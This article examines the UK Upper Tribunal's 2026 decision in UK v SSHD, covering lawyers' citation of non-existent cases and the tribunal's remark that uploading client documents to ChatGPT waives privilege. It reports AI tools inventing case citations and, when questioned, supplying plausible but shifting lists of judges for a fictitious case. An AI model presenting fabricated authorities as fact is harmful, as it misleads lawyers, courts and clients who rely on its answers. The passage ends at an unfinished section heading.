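# The UK tribunal decision on uploading confidential client documents to ChatGPT

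## The decision and the legal ideas behind it

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), or UK v SSHD, is a decision about the professional conduct of two British immigration lawyers who had each relied on court cases that do not exist. Most of the decision concerns those false citations, which are known as hallucinations when an AI system produces them and presents them as fact. But it became well known for a short passage in which the three judges, Lindsley, Keith and Blundell, said that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, and so breaches the client's confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They added that the lawyer might have to answer to a professional regulator, and that the matter should in any event go to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection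 law.

The judges called ChatGPT an "open-source" tool, meaning a public AI tool, a chatbot that anyone can use on standard consumer terms. They contrasted it with closed AI tools, whose contracts and settings restrict who can store or see uploaded material.

The passage drew attention partly because the conduct is so ordinary. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* (2026), a law firm's briefing, opens with a solicitor who pastes a draft letter into a free chatbot to polish the wording. According to the firm, no English court or tribunal had previously commented directly on how such an upload affects privilege. Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click*, a briefing from another firm, also treats the case as the first of its kind and finds little room for doubt in the tribunal's conclusion. Peter Lee, a partner at Simmons & Simmons, was more careful in the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors.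 He thought it likely to be the first UK judgment to draw the link so explicitly, but described the passage as an observation, not a binding ruling in a dispute about privilege. Lee's description is better because of the kind of hearing the tribunal was holding.

### Names and dates

The letters "UK" in the case name are the initials of a person appealing in an immigration case, not an abbreviation of United Kingdom. The tribunal protected the person's identity with an anonymity order. "SSHD" stands for Secretary of State for the Home Department, the Home Secretary's formal title. In the same document, the judges dealt with the case of Fiza Munir, a Pakistani national who had come to Britain as a student. She was seeking judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

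The full title therefore names both people, and many lawyers shorten it to *Munir*, as Osborne Clarke did in *Upper Tribunal gives strict warning on the privilege risks when using AI* (2026). But the admitted uploads arose in UK's case. Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers, who acted for UK, admitted putting client material into ChatGPT. The judges recorded no such admission from Ms Munir's solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, who told them that his staff had no means of using AI at work. An early report from EIN, an immigration law information service, added to the confusion. *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse* (2026) describes both cases as judicial reviews, although UK's was an appeal.

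The tribunal heard Mr Mohammed on 15 October 2025. It had planned to hear Mr Rasheed the same day, but he asked for an adjournment because of a family bereavement and a pilgrimage he had already booked, so the judges heard him on 5 November. They issued the decision on 17 November 2025, but according to the Law Gazette it was not published until 19 February 2026. Its official reference is therefore from 2026: [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC).

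Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, one of the first press reports, attributed the warning to Judge Lindsley. Her name is at the foot of the decision, but its opening paragraph records that all three panel members contributed to it.

### The Upper Tribunal and its power over lawyers

If the Home Office refuses someone asylum, for example, that person can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the evidence. The losing side may then ask for permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. The Upper Tribunal's Immigration and Asylum Chamber also hears most immigration judicial reviews, which the High Court used to hear. Above it are the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. *A1 -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a Court of Appeal judgment of 26 June 2026, is a recent example of an appeal from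 this chamber.

The Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 makes the Upper Tribunal a superior court of record, like the High Court, and gives it the High Court's powers over matters incidental to its functions. The judges in UK v SSHD cited both provisions to explain why they could hold lawyers to account.

Lawyers call this power the Hamid jurisdiction, after *R (Hamid) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2012 High Court case. Solicitors were making late applications to the court, often at night, on behalf of people facing removal from the country, and some did not fill in the section of the form for explaining why the matter was urgent. *A cautionary tale* (Dave, 2012), a post on a housing law blog, quotes the court's warning at length. In future the court would summon the responsible solicitor, together with the firm's senior partner, to explain the failure in open court.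 It would name the firm and refer persistent offenders to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The presiding judge, Sir John Thomas, hoped that no more hearings of this kind would be necessary.

Many more followed. In *R (Sathivel)*, a judgment on three more immigration cases, the High Court (2018) observed that the misconduct had not stopped and described the procedure that had since developed. A judge who thinks that a lawyer has acted improperly can record this in an order and pass the papers to the judge in charge of Hamid matters. That judge may send the lawyer a "show cause" letter setting out the concerns and inviting a response. If the response is inadequate, the case can go to a hearing before a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two or more judges. The court can admonish the lawyer or send the file to the regulator, and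 some solicitors had lost their right to practise after such referrals.

The *Sathivel* judges also described how the power came to be used in the Upper Tribunal. In a 2014 case, *Okondu*, the Upper Tribunal said it would adopt a similar procedure because it had taken over so much of the High Court's immigration work. It added that a lawyer does nothing wrong merely by bringing a weak case that fails, but that it is wrong to argue such a case in a professionally improper way.

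In June 2025 the High Court used the same power to address the use of AI in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment of Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson that joined two cases. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five non-existent cases in a claim for temporary housing. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client, who was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million, had done with public AI tools. Of the 45 citations in that case, 18 were to judgments that do not exist. The judges held that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research, and that lawyers who use them have a professional duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives database of judgments. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, and the heads of firms and chambers must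 take practical steps to make sure their people comply. A lawyer who puts false citations before a court should generally expect a referral to the regulator, because a public rebuke will seldom be enough. In the worst cases the court can begin contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police. Ms Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the judges chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to the barristers' regulator. They also referred a solicitor in each case to the SRA.

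*Ayinde* was about accuracy, but the judges also touched on confidentiality. They pointed to the official guidance on AI for judges, first issued in December 2023, under which judges should not enter into a public AI tool any information that is not already in the public domain. They said this advice was just as relevant to lawyers. The Upper Tribunal repeated the warning in *UK v SSHD*, five months after *Ayinde*, and added the legal consequence, above all the statement about privilege.

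The Upper Tribunal had meanwhile begun to deal with invented cases cited in its own proceedings. Judge Lindsley, who later sat in UK v SSHD, was one of the two judges who decided *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* on 12 August 2025. By November, she and her colleagues reported a considerable increase in fictitious citations during the second half of the year, despite the publicity *Ayinde* had received.

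UK v SSHD was another Hamid hearing, an inquiry into lawyers' conduct, so the judges were not deciding either client's immigration claim. A barrister represented Mr Mohammed and Mr Rasheed spoke for himself, but no advocate appeared for the Home Secretary or the clients, and nobody was trying to obtain or withhold a privileged document. The panel referred Mr Rasheed to the SRA over false citations and poor supervision. It did not refer Mr Mohammed because he had already reported himself. Neither outcome depended on how uploading a document affects privilege.

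Lawyers call a remark like this *obiter*, from the Latin for "by the way", because the judge did not need it to decide the case. It therefore does not bind later courts. For example, if a judge rejects a claim because it came too late and adds that it would have failed anyway, the addition is *obiter*. Other judges may still find such a remark persuasive, especially when it comes from a specialist panel.

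### Confidentiality, privilege and waiver

The judges' short passage on uploads combines several ideas that English law treats separately. The broadest is the duty of confidentiality, which requires lawyers to keep a client's affairs secret unless the law or the client permits disclosure. A solicitor who tells a friend that a named client is facing deportation breaches the duty, even if the friend never repeats it. The duty comes from the lawyer's contract with the client and from the general law on confidential information, and the professional regulators also impose it through their codes of conduct. It continues after the lawyer has stopped acting for the client.

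Legal professional privilege is a client's right to withhold certain confidential legal communications from opponents, courts and authorities, however useful those communications might be as evidence. The rationale is that people will not speak frankly to a lawyer if the other side may later read what they said.

The right has two forms in English law. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client whose main purpose is to seek or give legal advice, such as a solicitor's letter warning a client that an appeal will probably fail. Litigation privilege also protects confidential communications with outsiders, such as witnesses and experts, if the main purpose is to conduct a legal dispute that has begun or is reasonably in prospect. For example, if a factory owner expects an injured worker to sue and therefore asks an engineer to examine the machine, the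 owner can normally withhold the engineer's report from the worker's lawyers.

Both forms of privilege depend on confidentiality. Birketts' *Using AI and the risk of waiving legal privilege*, another law firm's commentary on the case, calls this the core principle that the tribunal reaffirmed. A client cannot claim privilege for a letter that was never confidential, even if a lawyer wrote it. The phrase "public domain" is therefore important, because it describes information so generally accessible that nobody can still treat it as confidential.

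Waiver means giving up privilege, as happened in *Ayinde*. The judge who first dealt with the false citations in that case saw an email to the opposing side, apparently written by a paralegal named Sunnelah Hussain, that dismissed the errors as cosmetic. After a waiver of privilege, the High Court could read the lawyers' internal emails and notes. These showed that the barrister had drafted the text and that Ms Hussain had sent it on her supervisor's instructions. The judges cleared her of all fault.

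A client can also lose privilege without waiving it. If a thief copies a solicitor's letter of advice and posts it where millions read it, the client has waived nothing, but a court may find that the letter is no longer confidential. This distinction matters in UK v SSHD, where the judges spoke of waiver even though the adviser uploaded the documents and the privilege belonged to the client. Lee, in the Law Gazette, instead interprets their reasoning to mean that if an upload really does put a document in the public domain, the document loses the confidentiality on which privilege rests.

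Confidentiality is wider than privilege because it covers nearly everything a lawyer learns about a client through their work, whatever the source or purpose. For example, a Home Office letter refusing someone asylum may describe the person's health, family and reasons for fleeing, and the person's solicitor must keep it secret. But the letter is not in itself privileged, because it comes from the opposing side and contains no legal advice to the client. The solicitor's email explaining the letter to the client will usually be both confidential and privileged. Mr Mohammed told the tribunal that he had put both kinds of document into ChatGPT.

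Privilege also gives stronger protection than confidentiality. A court can order someone to hand over a confidential document if the case requires it, but it will not normally override a valid claim to privilege. If a client's papers are confidential but not privileged, a lawyer who exposes them can commit a disciplinary offence without causing any loss of privilege.

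## What happened in the two cases

### The citation of *Horleston*

Tahir Mohammed answered to two regulators. He worked at TMF Immigration Lawyers in Manchester under the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA), which regulates immigration advisers outside ordinary law firms. He held its highest accreditation, level 3, which covers representing clients before tribunals. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) also regulated him because he was a solicitor with a current practising certificate and did consultancy work for a solicitors' firm.

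Mr Mohammed's client, UK, had lost an appeal in the First-tier Tribunal and wanted permission to take it further. Mr Mohammed drafted the grounds of appeal, dated 17 March 2025. One issue was sufficiency of protection, meaning whether the authorities in a person's home country can protect them from the harm they fear. On this point he cited a Court of Appeal decision, *Horleston v SSHD* [2007] EWCA Civ 654.

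A reference of that kind gives the year, the court and a serial number, and identifies a single judgment. This one identifies *South Tyneside Metropolitan Borough Council v Anderson*, a dispute about equal pay for female support staff. BAILII, a free online library of British and Irish judgments, has no case called *Horleston*. In September 2025 the Upper Tribunal therefore sent TMF a notice to show cause, giving the firm seven days to name the person responsible, explain the citation and state explicitly whether a large language model such as ChatGPT had helped to draft the grounds.

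Mr Mohammed replied the same day. He took responsibility for the grounds, accepted that the reference belonged to the equal-pay case, and blamed human error and his own failure to check. He denied "unequivocally" that anyone had used a large language model to draft them. He wrote that the firm's policy was not to use AI for legal grounds and arguments, though it occasionally used AI "to assist in administrative tasks such as summarising decision letters". That admission was the first sign of the uploads that later made the case well known. He also argued that a referral to his regulator would be disproportionate, because the mistake was isolated and a referral would affect the firm's ability to serve vulnerable clients.

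His account changed after the tribunal told him it would hold a Hamid hearing. In a witness statement of 10 October, he said he was still certain that he had not used ChatGPT to create the grounds. But he had found no search in his browsing history that explained the citation, and with no other explanation, he could no longer rule out that AI had invented the case. He said he had understood the risks of AI only since receiving the notice, and had educated himself from the SRA's website because the IAA had issued no specific guidance. He had since told his staff not to use any AI tool for the firm's work. He also described personal difficulties that had caused him distress and anxiety.

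On 14 October, the day before the hearing, he emailed the IAA and the SRA to report himself and enclosed the statement. According to the decision, he said he had unknowingly cited a non-existent case in grounds of appeal. The judges do not mention client documents in their summary of the emails and the statement.

The judges opened the hearing by telling Mr Mohammed that they would not report him to the IAA, because he had already reported himself. They then asked him questions, hoping to learn enough to guide other practitioners. He was still unsure where *Horleston* had come from. His best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on "AI Mode", an option under Google's search box that answers a query with AI-written text.

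Slaughter and May's *privilege and ai hallucinations*, a law firm's summary of the decision, gives AI Mode as the source of the invented case, but the judges recorded this only as his guess. The dates also count against it, because Google did not launch AI Mode in Britain until late July 2025, four months after the date on the grounds. If that date is correct, a more likely Google source is the AI-written summaries the company was already placing above ordinary search results.

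### What he put into ChatGPT

Mr Mohammed made the admission about client documents during the same questioning. He was clear that he had not used ChatGPT to write grounds of appeal, but he had drafted emails to clients explaining Home Office decisions and put the drafts into ChatGPT to improve them. He had also uploaded the Home Office's decision letters so that ChatGPT could summarise them for clients. He told the panel that he now realised this was a data breach, and that he would inform the clients, the IAA and the SRA.

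The emails Mr Mohammed described were his own drafts, and the decision does not mention him uploading anything a client wrote, or any witness statement or medical report. The drafts and letters could still have contained sensitive facts, since an explanation of a refusal will often repeat parts of the client's story. The judges later referred to "client letters", and Gatehouse Chambers' *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026), an article by two barristers, refers to confidential client correspondence. Either phrase could suggest messages written by clients.

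The decision leaves out most of what a technical or legal assessment of the uploads would need. It does not record:

- whether Mr Mohammed had a free, paid or business account;
- whether he had changed the settings that control the use of conversations for training;
- whether he had removed names and reference numbers;
- how many clients the documents concerned, or over what period;
- whether any of those clients had agreed to it, or whether UK was among them.

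The decision also mentions no evidence from OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, or from any technical expert. These gaps are understandable, because the judges had called the hearing to deal with a false citation and had already decided not to make a referral. But the panel made its statement about the public domain without any finding about what happened to these documents.

### The judges' own test

As far as the panel could establish, no reported case called *Horleston* had ever existed. Yet when the panel asked Google's AI about it, the AI described a case about fairness and asylum applications and named the Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided it. When the panel reworded the question slightly, the AI gave different sets of judges. The names were all plausible because each person had been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

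In *AI in law*, a commentary on an Irish legal news site, Copeland describes this as a practical fact-finding exercise. It was informal, and the decision does not give the wording of the questions, the number of attempts or the Google product used. The test could not establish how the name had entered Mr Mohammed's grounds months earlier, because a system that supplies details about *Horleston* when asked may not have invented the name. But it did show why asking an AI system to confirm a citation is a poor check. A lawyer who asked once would have received a credible list of judges, and would have seen the list change only by asking again.

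A barrister had made that mistake in front of the same tribunal a few months before. In *MS Bangladesh*, the August 2025 decision on invented cases, the panel was concerned about a citation of *Y (China)*. It gave the barrister, Mr Rahman, a copy of *Ayinde* and asked him to consider his position over lunch. He came back and said he had researched the matter on ChatGPT, that the citation was correct, and that Lords Justices Pill and Sullivan and Sir Paul Kennedy had decided the case. The panel told him to produce the judgment or explain what had happened. He gave the clerk nine stapled pages, which turned out to be an internet printout with misleading statements about the fictitious case. As with *Horleston*, the reference attached to the invented name belonged to a real case, *YH (Iraq)*.

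The judges concluded from their own test that the danger was not confined to "generative AI models such as ChatGPT", and that Google's AI was equally likely to produce false results. The contrast is technically inaccurate, because Google's AI answers also come from a generative model, but the practical warning is sound because a lawyer can receive AI-written text without deciding to use a chatbot. The panel praised specialist legal software when used by properly trained professionals, and was not against AI in general.

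### Mr Rasheed and the four false citations

The judges said the second case was mainly about supervision. Fiza Munir wanted to remain in Britain under the Graduate Route, which lets former students stay and work. After the Home Office refused her application and upheld the refusal on review, her solicitors, City Law Practice in Birmingham, applied for judicial review on 26 June 2025. Their grounds ran to twenty single-spaced pages and carried the firm's name but no individual's signature.

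Judge Blundell, who later sat on the Hamid panel, considered the papers on 20 August and refused permission for the claim to proceed. He also listed four authorities that he could not find as cited, including one with the name of a case he had decided himself.

| Case and reference in the grounds | Nearest real decision | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Dzineku-Liggison*, High Court, [2020] EWHC 3386 | *Dzineku-Liggison* [2020] UKUT 222 (IAC), Judge Blundell's own decision | Wrong court and reference; the real decision did not rest on the legal point in the grounds |
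| *Patel*, Court of Appeal, [2011] EWCA Civ 811 | *Patel* [2011] UKUT 211 (IAC), according to the firm | Wrong court and reference; Judge Blundell could find no *Patel* case that supported the point |
| *Muhandiramge*, High Court, [2010] EWHC 2568 (Admin) | *Muhandiramge* [2015] UKUT 675 (IAC) | Wrong court, year and reference; the real case has nothing to do with the scheme under discussion |
| *OE (Nigeria)*, Upper Tribunal, [2010] UKUT 35 (IAC) | *E-A (Nigeria)* [2011] UKUT 315 (IAC), according to the firm | Wrong name, year and reference; no case has the reference in the grounds |

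The judge ordered the firm's compliance officer, who is responsible for making sure it follows the SRA's rules, to identify who had drafted the grounds. Zubair Rasheed, who held that role and was also named on the claim form, replied that a "part-time trainee lawyer", Waheed Malik, had drafted them under his supervision. In a later letter, he said that Mr Malik had relied on an outdated precedent (an earlier document that lawyers reuse as a model), practitioners' blogs and personal notes. Mr Rasheed took full responsibility, but said that he had been caring for his mother after a stroke and had not made his usual checks.

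At the hearing on 5 November, which he attended alone, much of this account weakened. He described Mr Malik as a "very junior caseworker" who had since left the firm. When the judges asked whether the two were related, he did not answer at first, then said that Mr Malik was his brother. According to the medical evidence, their mother was in hospital in August, two months after the firm filed the grounds. The judges thought his claim that staff could not use AI showed a worrying lack of understanding, since anyone with access to Google has access to AI. Yet they also recorded that he accepted his brother had relied on AI-generated citations in this case.

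The judges tried to find out who had worked on the file. Mr Rasheed said a spreadsheet listed the names, and the panel adjourned briefly so he could get it from his office. He handed up his laptop, but the spreadsheet had no entry for Ms Munir's case. He explained that the firm removed cases six months after closing them, then suggested four months, although Judge Blundell had refused permission less than three months earlier. When the judges pressed him for a date, he said the firm would have deleted the entry in March 2025. That was before the firm began the court claim and, by his own account, before Ms Munir first approached the firm in April or May.

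The missing record mattered because other clients might have been affected. Mr Rasheed's estimates of how many other cases his brother had worked on varied from two to four. "Nothing is for sure," he told the panel. He had deleted the outdated precedent and could not say clearly what sort of document it was. He said he had been searching files "day and night" for other errors, but his witness statement had not mentioned a search. The judges were concerned that he was tailoring his answers to minimise their worries.

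### Why the panel referred only one of them

Mr Rasheed's referral to the SRA covered his failure to supervise his brother in this case and an unknown number of others. The judges accepted that he had fifteen years of unblemished practice and genuinely regretted what had happened. But they did not accept his mother's illness as an adequate explanation, and his oral evidence strengthened the case for referral. They also rejected his argument that the authorities in some way supported the points in the grounds. The barrister in *Ayinde* had tried a similar defence, comparing her citations to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. The panel answered that the label matters because a wrong reference sends a judge looking for a case that is not there.

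Mr Mohammed avoided a referral only because he had reported himself to his regulators, as EIN notes in its summary. The judges said they would otherwise have referred him for putting a false citation before the tribunal without proper checks. He reported himself late, after the notice to show cause and one day before the hearing, but the panel did not hold that against him.

The judges said that a supervisor who lets a junior colleague's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior lawyer develop. The timing also counts against Mr Rasheed, though the judges did not discuss it. City Law Practice filed its claim twenty days after the *Ayinde* judgment, while Mr Mohammed's grounds predated it by nearly three months.

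The decision describes the self-report that made a referral unnecessary as being about the citation. For the ChatGPT uploads, the judges had only Mr Mohammed's assurance that he would tell his clients and regulators. The decision does not record whether he did.

No regulatory outcome for either man appears to have become public by early December 2026. Gatehouse Chambers described both cases in July 2026 without mentioning a result. Regulators can investigate in private and close a case without publishing a decision, so either case may be open or closed. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026), published in September, reports that a different person, a registered foreign lawyer, was later struck off for using AI-generated citations to defend himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal.

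## What the tribunal said about uploads and how far it binds

### Three versions of one statement

The judges first made their statement about uploads in paragraph 21 of the decision, shortly after explaining why they would not refer Mr Mohammed to his regulators. They repeated it in paragraph 60, the last paragraph, under the heading "Summary of General Conclusions". A third version is in headnote 4, part of the numbered summary at the top of the document.

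The core is the same each time. To put a client's documents into an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT, the Upper Tribunal wrote, "is to place this information on the internet in the public domain". A lawyer who does so will "breach client confidentiality and waive legal privilege". The versions differ in the details around this core:

| | Paragraph 21 | Paragraph 60 | Headnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
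| Documents | Client letters and Home Office decision letters | Confidential documents | Confidential documents |
| Professional regulator | The lawyer or firm needs to tell the regulator | The conduct "might itself warrant referral" to the regulator | The conduct might warrant referral to the SRA |
| ICO | The lawyer or firm would "be advised to consult" it | The conduct "should, in any event, be referred" to it | Same as paragraph 60 |
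| Closed AI tools | Available for tasks such as summarising "without these risks", with Microsoft Copilot as the example | No mention | No mention |

Paragraph 21 opens with the words "We also observe" and stays close to the facts Mr Mohammed had admitted. In paragraph 60, the judges dropped those opening words and extended the statement to all confidential documents. This made the claim about privilege less accurate, since many confidential documents were never privileged. Paragraph 21 has a similar flaw because it includes the Home Office's letters, which were not themselves privileged.

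The two positions on the professional regulator are compatible. In paragraph 21 the judges were addressing the lawyer who made the upload, and they treated telling the regulator as necessary. In paragraph 60 they did not specify who would make the referral, so they may have had in mind a judge who discovers an upload and must decide how to respond.

The two positions on the ICO are harder to reconcile. A lawyer advised to consult the ICO can still decide not to, whereas paragraph 60 leaves no such choice. The judges gave no reason for the change and cited no data protection legislation. The decision also does not record any referral of Mr Mohammed's uploads to the ICO, although paragraph 60 seems to require one. His promise to report the uploads, as the judges recorded it, did not include the ICO.

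The headnote's mention of only the SRA is probably a drafting slip. Mr Mohammed's work at TMF came under the IAA, and headnote 2, on supervision, refers to the SRA "or other professional body". In English law a headnote is only an aid to readers, so the body of the decision prevails. But many people read only the headnote, which omits the judges' view that some AI tools are safe for client documents.

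### The chain of reasoning

Set out in full, the reasoning in paragraph 21 has five steps:

1. A lawyer uploads a client's document to a public AI tool.
2. The document is therefore in the public domain.
3. The lawyer has therefore breached the client's confidentiality.
4. The lawyer has therefore waived privilege in the document.
5. The lawyer must therefore report the upload.

The tribunal's reasoning depends on treating uploading a document to ChatGPT as placing it in the public domain. The judges gave no support for this, and they did not say who could see the document after the upload, or how.

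The panel may have drawn on the official guidance for judges. Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026) points out that the tribunal's approach is consistent with the October 2025 edition, which tells judges to treat every public AI tool as capable of making public whatever they enter. Judges can follow that precaution without knowing what a particular tool does with the text. The panel went further and stated as fact that uploading information makes it public. Whittaker's *AI and privilege*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the decision does not refer to the updated guidance. However, the panel relied heavily on *Ayinde*, in which the High Court had discussed an earlier edition.

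If the document really is in the public domain, uploading it was clearly a breach of confidentiality, just as publishing a client's letter without permission would be. The judges did not consider whether a client might have agreed to the upload.

The judges' claim about waiver needed more support. As they worded it, waiver follows from the document being in the public domain and does not depend on the breach. This makes sense, because clients who publish their own lawyer's advice breach no duty but may well lose the privilege. But the judges did not explain how an adviser's upload could give up a right that belongs to the client, or say whether the client would lose that right against everyone or only against OpenAI, which received the text. They cited no authority on privilege. The six judgments they cited at the start, from *Hamid* to *Ayinde*, are about the conduct of lawyers.

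The judges also asserted the duty to report without supporting it. In the preceding paragraph of the decision, they quoted the IAA's code of standards, but only its rule against misleading courts and tribunals. The closest thing to support was Mr Mohammed's acceptance that he had committed a data breach and his promise to report it.

The judges understandably took much more care over false citations, since these were the reason for the hearing. They quoted the High Court's guidance and answered Mr Rasheed's counter-arguments. The passage on uploads has the judges' authority behind it, but not the reasoning that would normally accompany a ruling.

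The tribunal's reassurance about Microsoft Copilot is also unsupported. In his article *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, Fields, a barrister who also builds AI tools, calls it "right by accident" because any protection comes from contract terms that the tribunal did not examine. He reads the passage as saying that placing information in the public domain waives privilege, not that using AI does. On his reading, the judges only assumed that consumer tools place information in the public domain and closed ones do not. This narrower reading fits the text, since paragraph 21 describes closed tools as ones "which do not place information in the public domain". It also makes the legal result depend on whether each tool actually does so.

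### Why the passage is *obiter*

Paragraphs 21 and 60 are *obiter* because both lawyers' cases would have ended the same way without them. The panel had ruled out referring Mr Mohammed before it heard his account of the uploads.

Nobody present had a reason to contest the point either. Mr Mohammed, whose barrister was Alexis Slatter, had already conceded a data breach and no longer faced a referral by the panel. The clients could have argued that their privilege had survived, and the Home Secretary that it had been lost, but neither was represented at the hearing. The panel had no technical evidence and no claim to privilege before it.

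Fields therefore describes the remark as *obiter* "in the fullest sense". He considers an unargued assertion about a technical matter, made without evidence, the most fragile kind of judicial remark. He also relies on the judges' description of the matter as "principally about supervision". They wrote that about Mr Rasheed's case, but their introduction supports Fields's reading of the whole decision because it places the decision in the context of lawyers putting false information before the tribunal.

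Still, the passage was deliberate, because the panel repeated the warning in its general conclusions. It is best understood as professional advice from three specialist judges. Lawyers have good reason to take it seriously, but a court would still need argument and evidence to decide a dispute about privilege.

### The weight of a reported decision

The Upper Tribunal's official listing, *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026), gives the decision's status as "Reported". The immigration chamber gives this status to decisions it considers useful beyond the case in hand. Lawyers can cite reported decisions freely in later cases, but normally need permission to cite unreported ones. Reporting makes a decision more visible, but it does not make an *obiter* remark binding.

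First-tier Tribunal judges must follow the Upper Tribunal on points of law that it needed to decide. It did not need to decide the point about uploads, so a First-tier judge could depart from that passage, though few would do so without a strong argument. Another Upper Tribunal panel would usually follow a reported decision unless it was satisfied that the decision was wrong, and it would have more freedom to depart from a passage that was not needed for the decision.

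The High Court is not bound by Upper Tribunal decisions, even on points that were essential to the result. Osborne Clarke describes such decisions as highly persuasive and often followed, but a point that nobody argued carries less weight. The firm accepts that the High Court might distinguish between posting information publicly on the internet and entering it into an AI tool. It also suggests that the court might prefer a strict rule like the one in patent law, where an invention counts as public once its owner has told even one person who is free to use the information. A judge who adopted that rule could reach the tribunal's result without finding that anyone else could read the document online.

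Other firms expect the higher courts to agree with the tribunal. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* says that the decision does not bind the High Court but that a different ruling would be surprising. DAC Beachcroft sees the tribunal's comments as a strong indication of how the courts would decide. These predictions could prove correct even if a later court gave the comments little weight, because it could hear evidence about the tool and reach the same conclusion for its own reasons.

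The warning already has practical force for lawyers. An immigration lawyer who ignores it may later have to explain themselves to the same judges. According to Fields, the Law Society and the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, both cite the warning in their guidance on AI. The Chancellor of the High Court also discussed the wider subject in an April 2026 speech, Judiciary UK's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026).

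### "Held" or "observed"

Lawyers normally write that a court "held" something when they mean that it decided the point. Hill Dickinson and Slaughter and May both used the word for the statement on uploads, as did Spencer West's July 2026 briefing, *Paste, Wait, Waive*. Carter Camerons' *The court gave (privilege), and the court has taken (privilege) away* treats the decision and a High Court judgment in litigation between Aabar Holding and Glencore as updates to the law of privilege.

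The strongest wording came from a software company, Access Legal, whose *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* announced a survey of 200 UK legal professionals in which 59% of fee earners admitted using unapproved AI applications for client work. The company wrote that the tribunal had "confirmed" that this permanently waives privilege. But there was no earlier English ruling to confirm, and the judges did not describe the loss as permanent. They were also discussing public AI tools, and a tool may be unapproved for many reasons other than being public. The idea of permanence comes from a general rule, also stated in Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege*, that a client who has waived privilege cannot get it back, but that rule matters only if there has been a waiver.

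Other lawyers described the tribunal's remarks more exactly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article on Mondaq, *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*, uses the judges' own verb, "observe", in its title. A&O Shearman's *The intersection between AI and application of English privilege rules* (2026) says the tribunal dealt with the question, "albeit in a cursory way".

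The decision's layout probably encouraged the stronger reading. The phrase "We also observe" occurs only in paragraph 21, while Hill Dickinson and Spencer West quote or cite the later version of the statement, which lacks that phrase and appears among the general conclusions. The choice of verb matters because a client who reads that the tribunal "held" that uploads waive privilege may assume that a past upload has already ended their protection and hand over a document they could still have fought to withhold.

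### Later decisions

As of early December 2026, no widely known UK decision appears to have followed, doubted or departed from the passage. A lesser-known one may exist, since many tribunal decisions attract little notice. The better-known decisions on AI have mostly concerned what people submit to a court, and the passage on uploads has little bearing on such submissions.

In October, the barrister Matthew Lee recorded the hundredth entry in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which lists confirmed and suspected cases. He provisionally classified 64% of the entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and only 18% as involving lawyers or law firms acting for others. People without a lawyer may also put sensitive papers into a chatbot, but the judges in UK v SSHD were addressing professionals who hold other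 people's confidential information.

The Upper Tribunal returned to AI that autumn. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reported guidance that the tribunal issued while dismissing five appeals under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens and their relatives stay in Britain. The judges had seen fake bank statements and birth certificates that looked authentic, and they warned that AI's ability to generate documents could threaten the integrity of the appeal system. In a separate case, Judge Keith, who had sat in UK v SSHD, criticised a London firm, Sarker Solicitors, for filing seriously misleading material. Two people at the firm had reported themselves to the SRA for using AI to write the grounds of appeal and the skeleton argument, a written outline of a party's case.

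A First-tier Tribunal decision of 5 October 2026 came closer to the subject of uploads. Matthew Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes an asylum appeal in which a witness wrote a letter in Arabic about the appellant's membership of the Muslim Brotherhood and translated it with ChatGPT. The judge noticed a leftover sentence at the end offering to adapt the letter into a formal affidavit. The witness explained that his daughter had compared the translation with the original. In the paragraphs Lee quotes, the judge regretted that the appellant's solicitors had not spotted the sentence before filing the letter, and recorded that the opposing advocate did not ask him to give the evidence less weight because of the translation. The judge did not discuss confidentiality in those paragraphs, although the letter contained sensitive political information. This does not depart from UK v SSHD, because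 the witness was not a lawyer and intended the letter to be used as evidence.

Employment tribunals, where privilege disputes also arise, had produced no authority on AI and privilege when Linklaters considered the question in May 2026. The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber cannot bind them, because their appeals go to a different body. Osborne Clarke thinks a court in England and Wales will almost certainly have to decide a real dispute over privilege and AI eventually.

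## What happens to a document uploaded to an AI tool

In the judges' view, uploading a document to ChatGPT puts it in the public domain. This is a claim about how ChatGPT works, so it can be tested against the providers' terms and several well-documented incidents. The judges' wording needs correcting first, because it distinguishes between AI tools on the wrong basis.

### "Open source" and "closed source"

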